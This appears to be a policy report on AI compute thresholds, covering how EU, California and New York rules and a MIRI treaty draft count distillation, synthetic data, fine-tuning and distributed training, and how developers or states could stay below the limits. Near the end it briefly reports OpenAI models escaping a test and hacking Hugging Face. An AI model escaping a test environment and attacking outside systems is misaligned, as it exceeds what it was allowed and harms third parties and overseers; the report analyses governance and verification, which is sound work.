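The last row could matter if training methods change. The European threshold refers to floating-point operations, and the guidelines give these equal weight whatever their precision but do not mention integer operations. A developer that moved part of its training to integer arithmetic could argue that those operations do not count. The American texts avoid this problem by naming both integer and floating-point operations.

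### The distillation gap

A student model can gain much of its ability from compute that went into its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods can cut the compute needed for a given ability by up to a factor of about ten. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than models trained without a teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. These models were small by current standards, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure savings. Their tenfold figure is best treated as an upper estimate.

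The European guidelines count the operations a teacher uses to generate private text for its student, but not the teacher's own training. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations, uses 2 × 10^25 to generate private text, and spends 5 × 10^25 training a student on it. The student's count is 7 × 10^25. The toy agreement would still require a report on the teacher. But a law that applies only to released models might cover neither model if the developer never releases the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "incognito" model, and note that whether this route works depends on how well regulators check for models that companies use only internally.

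Another part of the guidelines may narrow the gap. The Commission treats everything a provider does to develop a model after a large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and names distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. On a broad reading, a student could be the same model as its teacher and carry the same duties, regardless of its own compute count. On a narrower reading, a student with its own large pre-training run is a new model. It is not clear from the guidelines which reading applies.

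If the toy agreement used the European count, the data-writing case would exceed its limit, because that count includes the operations spent generating the text. But if the developer published the text, the guidelines would let it leave those operations out, and its count would drop below the limit. The Commission excludes them because people may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data. That is a good reason when a developer collects text from the internet, but a weak one when it generated the text itself. However, publishing would give the data to competitors, and the Commission could object, since it assesses each case individually.

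New York's original provision instead covered a student model because its teacher was a frontier model, without adding the teacher's operations to the student's. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend a similar rule. The New York State Senate bill defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. That definition would have excluded a student as large as its teacher. The provision would also have missed a student whose teacher was just below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would address this second gap by lowering the threshold tenfold for any distilled model.

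### Counting the whole project

Casper and colleagues want developers to count all the computation they spend on a project, including a chip's mathematically unnecessary multiplications by zero. Their rule also covers computation used to prepare data, train a teacher model, and develop versions that the company later abandons. They worry that exempting any activity would give developers a reason to move work into it.

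Casper and colleagues illustrate this with DeepSeek-V3, whose developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported direct costs of less than $6 million. They say the model gained a good deal from distillation of another DeepSeek model, R1, and that the reported figure left out R1's training. They conclude that the true cost was much greater, but they had no figure for R1, so the example shows that something was left out but not how much. The figure was also a published cost estimate, which DeepSeek was not using to avoid a legal threshold. The European guidelines would allow a developer in the same position to leave out the teacher model's training.

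Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude the computation behind models and data that other people have made freely available, partly because nobody may know how much it took. Anyone can use such resources without effort, so a regulator also learns little from them about what sets one developer apart. To stop companies from releasing a half-finished model and then excluding its computation, regulators could still count the computation behind anything the same developer had openly released within, for example, the previous six months.

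Another exclusion covers work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child sexual abuse material from training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. If this work counted, a developer near the limit would have a reason to do less of it. But safety work can also make a model more capable, and companies may describe ordinary improvements as safety measures. Casper and colleagues would require a justification that auditors can check.

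They also accept reasonable estimates. A company that pays to use another firm's closed model won't know exactly how many operations its requests took. The European guidelines also allow an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 1.0 × 10^26 operations when the true count was 1.3 × 10^26, provided the lower figure was its honest best judgement.

### How much fine-tuning should count

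Counting all fine-tuning would affect many people whose work is far from the frontier. Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on one website at the end of 2024. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest ignoring it unless it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether at once or over several stages.

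They derive this figure from a study of how a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. Error in that study varied by about 1% by chance, so they look for an improvement of about 2%. If error is proportional to C^−0.15, the necessary increase in computation is

$$\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{old}}} = 0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$$

or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

This calculation assumes that further training works about as efficiently as more pre-training would. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length, can be far more efficient. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o using less than 10% more computation. The score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 also spends more computation on each answer. OpenAI has not published the figures, so the 10% is an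 informed guess. If it is right, the 15% rule would have excluded the training that turned GPT-4o into o1.

SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, had a different gap because it counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10^25, and stayed outside the definition. SB 53 closes that gap by adding together the compute from each stage.

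### One project, four totals

Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data. It then uses 3 × 10^25 to generate outputs for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 for the resulting weight updates. It uses another 2 × 10^25 on runs that it discards. The project takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations in total.

The table shows how many operations each rule would count, in units of 10^25. It assumes that the developer's staff learned from the discarded runs but used nothing else from them, that none of the work was purely for safety, and that California's wording excludes synthetic data.

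| Part of the project | Updates to the final model only | California and New York | EU guidelines | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Synthetic data | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Outputs for reinforcement learning | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Resulting weight updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discarded runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **5** | **8** | **13** | **15** |
| Above 10^26? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

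It is unsettled whether the two state laws count the compute used to generate synthetic data. If a court included it, the model's total would rise to 1.3 × 10^26 operations and both laws would cover the model.

The example relies heavily on generated text, which takes 125% as much computation to produce as pre-training does. Epoch AI reports a figure of about 25% for Microsoft's phi-4 and calls that a relatively extreme case. At 25%, the whole project would total 1.1 × 10^26 and still exceed the limit, but the European count would be 9 × 10^25.

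### Three layers apply the same rule

The toy agreement counts only updates to the final model, but the operator must account for everything its chips do, so it declares all five jobs.

The chips certify every job. For each training job, the records identify the weights at the start and end, so a Verifier can trace the final model back through reinforcement learning to pre-training. The jobs on that path total 5 × 10^25 operations. The path excludes two jobs that generated text without changing any weights, as well as the discarded runs, which ended in weights the developer did not use. The chip records therefore accurately show a run below the limit.

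An inspector then visits the site. She compares the declared jobs with the power readings, questions the engineers and finds that everything happened as declared. She knows about the synthetic data and the discarded runs, but when she applies the agreement's definition, she also gets 5 × 10^25 and correctly reports that the developer had no reportable run to declare.

The cryptographic proof concerns only the sum. Let a_j be the number of operations in job j, and let w_j be 1 if the definition counts that job and 0 if it does not. The program calculates

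$$S = \sum_j w_j a_j$$

and outputs whether S exceeds 10^26. With the jobs in the order of the table, the narrow rule sets w to (1, 0, 0, 1, 0). S is then 5 × 10^25, and the proof establishes that "no" is the correct output.

A rule that counts the whole project sets every w_j to 1. S becomes 1.5 × 10^26, and all three layers now show that the developer should have reported the model. The measurements are the same. Only the values of w have changed, and every layer takes those from the definition.

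### What a broad count costs

A broad count fixes the problem in this example, which is a reasonable argument for adopting one. It would also make evasion riskier, because the developer, which can tell the truth about every job under the narrow rule, would have to hide or mislabel some of them, and verification layers can detect that.

But verifiers would have more to establish. They would have to trace text from the model that wrote it to the model trained on it, because a job that writes training data can look much like one that answers customers' questions. Cryptographic fingerprints could link the text a developer keeps to a training set, but they would not help with rejected samples, which count under the European guidelines even though they never enter the training set. Verifiers would also need to decide which discarded runs belonged to which project. Accounting for all chip use would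 show that these jobs took place, but not what they were for.

When several models share work, measurement alone cannot determine how much of it counts toward each model. Suppose the developer in the example uses the same synthetic data for five models, and the discarded runs taught it something useful for all five. If it divides both equally, this model's share is 1 × 10^25 for the data and 0.4 × 10^25 for the runs. Its total falls from 1.5 × 10^26 to 9.4 × 10^25, just below the limit. Counting the full amount for every model would avoid this, but would count the same operations five times. The European guidelines have no rule for dividing shared work. Casper and colleagues accept that some grey areas are inevitable, for instance when basic research later contributes to a particular model.

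Counting a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total would put many minor models over the threshold. If the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, even a tiny student made to run on a phone would exceed 10^26. Drafters would also have to decide whether to count the training of the teacher's own teacher.

Developers need to know early whether a rule applies to them. The European guidelines ask them to estimate cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run and to monitor it afterwards. Developers can plan pre-training fairly well, but cannot know in advance how many runs they will discard.

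California has written some of these concerns into law. The California Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the definition will apply, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. All three favour a narrow count of training compute. But the department must also ensure that the definition applies to models at the frontier, which may require a broader count as developers rely more on generated data.

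Even a complete count would treat every operation as equally useful. Epoch AI argues that researchers don't understand well enough how different kinds of training contribute to capabilities or interact. A developer can also use more computation when people use the model, and no count of training compute includes those operations. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each request can make up for about 100 times less training, although this makes every answer more expensive.

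Itemised accounting reports, which Casper and colleagues also propose, would avoid some of these problems. A developer would list each kind of work separately, with estimates and reasons for any exclusions, in a form that auditors could check. In the example, a regulator would see five figures and could notice that the legal total was a third of the whole. Regulators could also compare developers and learn which exclusions were growing. But the breakdown would reveal how a company trains its models. A proof that gave only a yes or a no would keep that secret, though it would also hide the details that make the report useful.

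The duty to report also needs the right trigger. The European guidelines require a developer to send the Commission its estimate and describe its method within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers whose count stays below the threshold have no such duty, so if itemised reports used the same trigger, regulators would receive none from a developer that had kept its total low by using an exclusion. Drafters could require reports at a much lower total, or base the duty on all the computation a developer uses, but either change would cover more companies.

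## Laws and company disclosures: which models and developers are covered

A rule that limits training compute must also specify whether the total is for a training run, a finished model, a family of related models or a developer. The same operations can produce a different total for each, and only some of those totals may exceed the limit.

### Four ways to group the same work

Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations. It trains one copy with another 2 × 10^25 to make a coding model, and a second copy with another 2.5 × 10^25 to make a science model. It also trains an unrelated video model with 4 × 10^25. The table shows the largest total under each grouping, in units of 10^25.

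| The limit applies to | Work in the largest total | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run | Pre-training the base | 7 | No |
| A model | The base and the science training | 9.5 | No |
| A family | The base, coding and science training | 11.5 | Yes |
| A developer | All four jobs | 15.5 | Yes |

The toy agreement applies its limit to each training run separately. This is the easiest grouping to verify, but it misses training done in stages. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model, tests it, and later trains the same weights with another 5 × 10^25, neither run exceeds 10^26, although the total is 1.2 × 10^26. Developers have ordinary reasons to work this way, such as adding recent data to a model they already sell.

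California's SB 53 applies its compute threshold to each model separately. The law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), confirms that a model's total includes later training, so the law covers the staged model. But the coding and science models are separate, and each stays below the threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines come closer to applying a threshold to a whole family of models, because they treat a provider's later work on a pre-trained model as part of the same model's lifecycle. In this example the difference has no effect in Europe, because the base model alone is far above the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

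Drafters can also set a separate, lower limit for post-training, which starts from an existing model. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes a proposed international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and prohibit those above 10^24, but the prohibition on post-training runs would begin at 10^23, a tenth of the general limit.

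### Covered models without covered developers

Laws impose duties on people and companies, so they must also define who counts as a model's developer. The California Department of Technology page defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power on it to exceed the limit. A company can therefore help make a covered model without being a covered developer.

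Suppose two companies each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to one model. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but neither company fits the literal definition of a developer, because neither used more than 10^26 operations itself. A regulator could argue that the joint project counts as one "person". The computing test does not mention affiliates, although the revenue test does. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

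The European guidelines address joint projects more directly. They usually treat a consortium's coordinator as the model's provider, though in some cases the consortium itself may be the provider.

An openly released base model raises a similar problem. Suppose a research group publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. If California counts both amounts toward the finished model, it is over the limit and counts as a frontier model. But neither the group nor the company is a frontier developer, because the group's own model was below the limit and the company used only 2 × 10^25 operations.

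This result is partly deliberate. The law is meant to cover developers who are themselves at the frontier. Without that condition, a hobbyist who briefly fine-tuned a very large open model could take on the same legal duties as a large company. If one company performs both steps, its own compute use adds up to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, even if it publishes the base model first.

In Europe, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The company here used 22%, so it would not become a provider. The research group would still have duties because its base model exceeds the European limit. But a series of companies could each add 30% to the training compute of the model they received. After three such additions, the model's total training compute would be more than twice the original, though no company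 would have exceeded the one-third threshold.

### Records that link separate jobs

A rule that adds up linked work is useful only if someone can find the links. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this problem with one in finance. Banks must report large cash transactions, so some customers split a large deposit into smaller ones. American law therefore adds together a customer's deposits on the same day and makes it an offence to split them to avoid a report.

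Seferis and Fist conclude that regulators could probably detect the equivalent in AI if cloud companies kept and shared suitable records. The companies would need to confirm each customer's identity and log basic facts about each job, such as the hardware, duration and energy use. They would then report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using identification numbers instead of names. Cloud companies already collect most of this information but only partly share it. Seferis and Fist see politics as the main obstacle, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a procedure.

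Their conclusion assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training and that developers rent from them. A state or company with its own data centres has no outside supplier to check its identity. Job records also don't show who owns a subsidiary or what two partners have agreed. Under the toy agreement, attested chip records could show which weights each job started from, but inspectors would need contracts and ownership records to see how the organisations involved are connected.

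None of this helps if the combined total is still below the limit.

### Frontier models below the limit

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that co-founder Sam McCandlish published the same information on X. He said that many of the models used far fewer than 10^26 operations and that outsiders often overestimate the figures.

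Kaplan argues that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

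If training methods become g times as efficient each year, a model that once took C operations will take

$$C_t = \frac{C}{g^{\,t}}$$

after t years. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, started a discussion of the disclosure on the forum LessWrong, where Vladimir Nesov offered some possible figures. He supposes that the model Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. An equally capable model would then take 10^26, which is no longer above the limit. Another improvement of the same size would reduce the total to about 3.3 × 10^25. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show how quickly a model can drop out of a fixed category.

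Nothing in the disclosure suggests evasion. Efficient training saves any developer money, and Anthropic published the fact and asked for a lower limit. But the effect on verification would be the same as if Anthropic had used a loophole. If one of these models took 8 × 10^25 operations under the toy agreement, every layer would be accurate and none would report a covered model, even if the model were the most capable in the world. Counting more kinds of operation would not help if the whole project stayed below 10^26.

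Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence than the toy agreement because both the models and the legal limit are real, but it gives no model-by-model totals. The models it counts as "most" may include small, cheap ones that legislators never wanted to cover. Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Fable and Mythos, having exceeded 10^26. The disclosure therefore supports the claim that the limit misses some frontier models, but it doesn't identify them or show how far below the limit they are.

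Whether a model exceeds 10^26 also depends on which training compute is counted. backslashN cites a clarification from McCandlish that the figures include post-training and reinforcement learning, but this does not settle whether they include synthetic data or a teacher model's training. Some of the models might exceed 10^26 if the whole project were counted.

It is unclear whether other companies' models follow the same pattern. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, AI companies usually keep training totals secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, but he has no access to their data.

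Independent checks would make the disclosure more useful, particularly because the disclosure supports Anthropic's policy proposals and advertises its efficiency. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its internal risk teams. The evaluators would monitor measures such as how the company allocates its computing power. They could also confirm the total computing power used for each model, and might be able to publish whether it is above or below a legal limit without revealing the exact figure.

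### Other routes into the law

Many of these models probably fall under the EU's AI Act anyway, because its limit is ten times lower. The Act, as adopted in 2024, also allows the Commission to designate a model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that limit. The Commission can consider benchmark results, the number of users and the size of the model, among other things. A developer must notify the Commission when its model passes the compute limit, but designation begins only when the Commission or its panel of scientific experts decides to examine a model.

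California has no similar power to designate a model, but its law can cover some of a developer's work because of the developer's status. If Anthropic has trained even one model using more than 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one, so it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the National Law Review, developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. A model below the limit does not require that report, even if the developer also has a larger model that does.

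The revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers, so it cannot bring in a company that the computing test leaves out. SB 53 would not apply to a company that earned $50 billion a year and led the industry with models that each took 9 × 10^25 operations. New York's amended law uses California's definition of a frontier model, so it has the same gap.

A real incident has already raised doubts about California's definitions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not cover the incident, and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote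 the law, considers that a mistake.

IT之家 reports that McCandlish attributes the omission to the law's reliance on the compute limit. The law's reporting criteria may also be part of the explanation. Most of the incidents that SB 53 requires developers to report involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so a hack that injured nobody might not have qualified even with a lower limit.

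### Whether to lower the limit to 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10^26 threshold a starting point. According to IT之家, the company has proposed since June 2026 lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models, and that regulators should also consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because efficient training keeps more of its models below the current threshold.

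A company that asks for rules on its own products has some credibility. But some rivals' larger runs already exceed 10^26, so the change would mostly subject Anthropic to duties those rivals already have.

The proposal became part of a wider argument in November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of development. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that these ideas had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

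David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a limit of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily, so the rule would help them against smaller competitors. He also said the proposed limit was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models.

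Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, since some models that advanced the frontier exceeded the proposed limit by less than a factor of ten. But the argument about costs doesn't depend on the comparison. At half of an H100's peak rate, 10^25 operations take about 2.8 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost under $6 million, which a fairly small company could afford, compared with about $56 million for 10^26.

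The rule's burden on that company depends on the duties attached to it. California already separates developers by revenue. According to the California Assembly analysis of SB 53, developers that meet only the computing test publish a high-level transparency report, while those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a full framework for catastrophic risks. If legislators lowered the compute limit within that structure, a small developer would have to publish only the high-level report. Sacks's objection is strongest against a law that lowers the limit and applies the same duties to everyone. However, a revenue test can miss a company that raises billions from investors and trains a powerful model before it sells much.

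Defenders of compute limits usually see them as an easy first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper, makes this case and recommends combining the limits with other measures. Developers can estimate the computation before training begins, and regulators don't need to agree on a test for danger first. A model above the limit receives closer scrutiny without anyone having to conclude that it is dangerous. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 partly because the law's reports will give legislators information they can use to refine it. It too says that the definition of a frontier model could be better.

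The filter argument supports a lower limit, because a closer look can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but a dangerous model that it misses never gets that look. The limit should therefore be low enough to catch the models of concern, with light duties for those just above it. Once some frontier models have fallen below 10^26, keeping the limit there makes sense only if the burden of the extra reports would outweigh their benefit.

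Under an international agreement, a lower limit also means monitoring smaller groups of chips. In the time ten thousand H100s take to perform 10^26 operations, a thousand could perform 10^25, and a hundred could perform 10^24, the level at which MIRI's proposed prohibition begins. backslashN worries that frontier training may soon need so little computation that unmonitored chips suffice, which would undermine agreements based on verifying compute. Nesov rightly replies that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities require, which can't be determined from company-wide statements about "most" models.

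### Fixed limits and moving ones

Advances in computing can also make a fixed limit too broad, as Orrick warned in 2025.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the size of that effect. They expect between 103 and 306 models to have exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 to have exceeded 10^26 (both 90% ranges). They also expect the number of new models above each limit to grow every year. On this forecast, lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the number of models above it. This is relevant to Sacks's objection, but the forecast counts models rather than companies, and one company may make many models.

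They also examine limits that move with the frontier. One version covers every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far:

$$T_t = \frac{1}{10}\,\max_{i \leq t} C_i$$

Here T_t is the limit at time t, and C_i is the training compute of each model up to that time. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify between 2025 and 2028. The number stays fairly stable because the limit rises with the largest runs, so a regulator could plan for the number of models it would have to examine.

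But such a limit depends on the largest training run, which may not produce the most capable model. If the largest run took 10^27 operations, as Sacks's figure suggests, the moving limit would be 10^26 and would exclude the same Claude models as California's fixed limit. If another company then completed a run of 5 × 10^27, the limit would rise to 5 × 10^26 and exclude more models, although none had become less capable. A moving limit can keep the category from growing too large, but it can worsen the omission of efficient models. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer might prefer to keep secret.

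The events of 2026 do not yet show whether the forecast was accurate. Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of most models, and McCandlish says they often overestimate it for Claude models, so a public tally may include some models that never passed 10^26. Epoch AI says its own projections are likely to err the other way, missing more models as a limit falls further behind the frontier, because developers are less likely to document smaller models publicly. Even a perfect forecast of how many models exceed 10^26 would not show whether the most capable models were among them.

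### Counting a developer's total

Another option, which Westover and Sheffield (2026) favor in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, is to limit the total computation that a company uses to improve AI capabilities. The simplest definition would count everything the company does. They prefer to exclude some work, including narrow safety research, so that companies can still use their remaining computing power for it. In doubtful cases, they would rather count an activity that does not speed up AI progress than leave out one that does.

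This approach could cover a developer whose individual models are efficient. Suppose a company trains five models with 8 × 10^25 operations each and uses another 6 × 10^26 on experiments. No model exceeds 10^26, but the company's total is 10^27. If Kaplan is right that research still needs a great deal of computation, frontier developers would probably find it harder to stay below a limit on total computation.

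A company-wide total would not identify which model to test, and it could cover a large company that trains many ordinary models. Regulators would also have to judge what counts as safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works when companies reframe their activities to avoid it, but they acknowledge that the definition would be easier to apply without some of these exclusions. In an international agreement, every verification layer would depend on the exclusions, and verifiers could count a developer's work only at the sites they knew about.

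## Facility rules: which sites must be declared

Verifiers learn about most sites from declarations, so an agreement has to define which sites a party must declare. The toy agreement relies on a "size limit" without saying what kind of size. Real drafters would have to choose a measure, and they have not settled on one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists questions that an international body would still have to answer before it could use tamper-resistant monitoring devices on AI chips. These questions include which chips are relevant to AI and what counts as a "data center" for registration and inspection.

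### Ways to measure a site

Counting chips is the simplest method, but it treats an old chip like a new one that is several times faster. Some proposals therefore use a site's combined computing speed instead. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three call for monitoring or licensing above a set speed: 16 H100s in one, 10^17 operations a second in another and 10^18 in the third. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, half its 8-bit rate, so the last two thresholds equal roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. A site with 500 H100s would be above two of the three thresholds.

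A site's power use is easier to measure from outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest a registry of data centres that draw more than 1 megawatt (MW), which is enough for about 1,000 H100s. It could include sites that have no AI chips today, since their owners could install some later. But as chips become more efficient, a site can do more computing while staying below 1 MW.

Drafters must also decide which chips to count together. A rule that treats each building separately misses clusters split across sites. A rule based on network speed groups chips with fast connections, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports doubts about such restrictions, because large-scale training can now use much slower connections than before. Grouping chips by owner, as Baker and colleagues do, covers linked buildings if verifiers can tell which companies are controlled by the same party.

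US export law already uses a facility definition. According to *The H20 Problem*, a report by the think tank IFP, US rules restrict the use of certain chips in supercomputers above set thresholds. IFP believes the Chinese company Tencent very likely broke these rules by installing Nvidia's H20 chips in a facility used to train a large model. Under such a rule, whether a chip is lawful can depend on the facility it is used in, so a regulator who knows only who bought it cannot tell whether the buyer has complied.

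### Hidden sites and exempt sites

Inspectors who visit every declared site, find every seal intact and confirm that the power readings match the declared work have good evidence about those sites but none about any others. Baker and colleagues therefore make the search for undeclared sites a separate subgoal (2.B). They also point out that a party planning a violation will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect 99% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of undeclared sites, the scheme as a whole offers about 30% protection, and better seals would not raise that figure.

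Even the 30% applies only to sites that a party had a duty to declare. A party that conceals a site with 50,000 chips breaks the rule, and a photograph of the building could help prove it. But if the limit is 16 chips, a university that keeps 12 H100s in a basement has nothing to declare, so an inspector who finds them has not found a violation.

A party could also run many small sites that secretly work together. A rule can forbid this, but an inspector who finds one of the sites will see something that looks much like the university's basement. To prove a breach, she needs evidence that links that site to the others.

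### How MIRI revised its definition

MIRI's drafters found a gap in their own rule about which sites must be declared. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), requires parties to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility. The original definition covered any set of chips with more combined computing speed than 16 H100s. Chips counted as one set if they were in one place, had connections between machines totalling more than 25 gigabits a second, or worked together over a network.

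The limit of 16 was a compromise. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the draft's threshold for monitoring training, and two years to perform 10^24, its threshold for prohibiting it. The 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Scher and colleagues also thought governments would find smaller clusters increasingly hard to locate. They allowed smaller sets of chips to stay outside declared facilities, but prohibited parties from breaking up a cluster to escape the rule.

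In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a change after Robi Rahman, a MIRI researcher, modelled training spread over many small sites and concluded that the definition left it feasible. The agreement already prohibited such training, because chips that work together over a network count as one cluster. But each site looked too small to require registration, and an operator whose site was discovered could deny that it was part of anything larger.

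MIRI responded by adding a limit on high-bandwidth memory. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), from a US congressional commission on China, describes this as stacked memory placed very close to the processor so that data can move between them quickly. An H100 has 80 GB of it, so the new limit is

$$16 \times 80\ \text{GB} = 1{,}280\ \text{GB}$$

A cluster is now covered if it exceeds the total speed or total memory of 16 H100s. Both criteria are needed because chips combine speed and memory in different proportions, and memory limits the size of the model a site can hold. For example, a party using chips with half an H100's speed and the same 80 GB of memory could keep 32 of them at an unregistered site under the original definition, for a total of 2,560 GB. The revised definition lowers that limit to 16 chips.

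The drafters chose the network limit of 25 gigabits a second partly to prevent training across unmonitored sites, and they acknowledged in their notes that memory matters, though less than speed. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), every earlier proposal or rule for reporting clusters also measured their size by computing power alone. Several groups of drafters therefore left out memory, although some may have copied others.

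The revision also missed a passage in an appendix to the agreement that still defines a covered cluster by speed alone, so an inspector who worked from the appendix would apply the old rule.

### What a simulation can support

MIRI claims that the memory limit "closes the distributed training loophole". It estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of evasion and forces a party to use five times as many sites. Rahman's full study, published in May, gives the same increase in sites but an extra cost of roughly 50%. It also states that the limit "does not make evasion impossible". A party could still use the loophole by staying below both limits at every site, if it accepted the expense.

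Both cost estimates come from a simulation that extrapolates well beyond the experiments behind it. The largest published training run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of 10^26. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to even smaller experiments, then extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times larger. Some of his assumptions, such as a plentiful supply of good training data, favour the evading party, while others probably understate what it could do. He considers it a robust finding that training spread over small sites could exceed existing limits, but warns that the exact values above 10^26 are substantially uncertain.

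A limit on speed leaves memory unrestricted, which is clear without a simulation. The simulation adds evidence that this omission matters and that a second limit would make evasion more expensive. It covers only the hardware and methods that Rahman included, so it is weaker evidence of how much more expensive evasion would be, and it cannot rule out the need for a third limit. MIRI also argues that whistleblowers, inspections and chip tracking would make a secret network very unlikely to stay secret. That may be right, but the simulation models only the training, not the chance of detection.

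The episode is still encouraging for drafters, because MIRI found the weakness before any state had signed the agreement. It did so about five months after publishing the text, by studying how a determined party would respond to it. Once a treaty is in force, correcting such a weakness might require every party's consent.

### An inventory of one million chips

Verifiers can check for missing chips without knowing where undeclared sites are. Suppose manufacturers have produced one million H100-equivalent AI chips and inspectors have counted 930,000 at declared sites, so 70,000 are somewhere else. How to interpret that gap depends on whether the agreement requires parties to declare large sites or to register every chip.

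| Where the missing chips might be | If parties declare only large sites | If owners register every chip |
|---|---|---|
| At sites below the size limit | Lawful, with no record required | Lawful if the owners have registered them |
| Broken or destroyed | No explanation required | The owner must account for them |
| In transit or in a shop | No explanation required | The seller or buyer must account for them |
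| At a large undeclared site | A breach, if someone finds the site | A breach, which missing entries may reveal |
| Nowhere, because of a counting error | Hard to distinguish from the other cases | Officials can check the disputed serial numbers |

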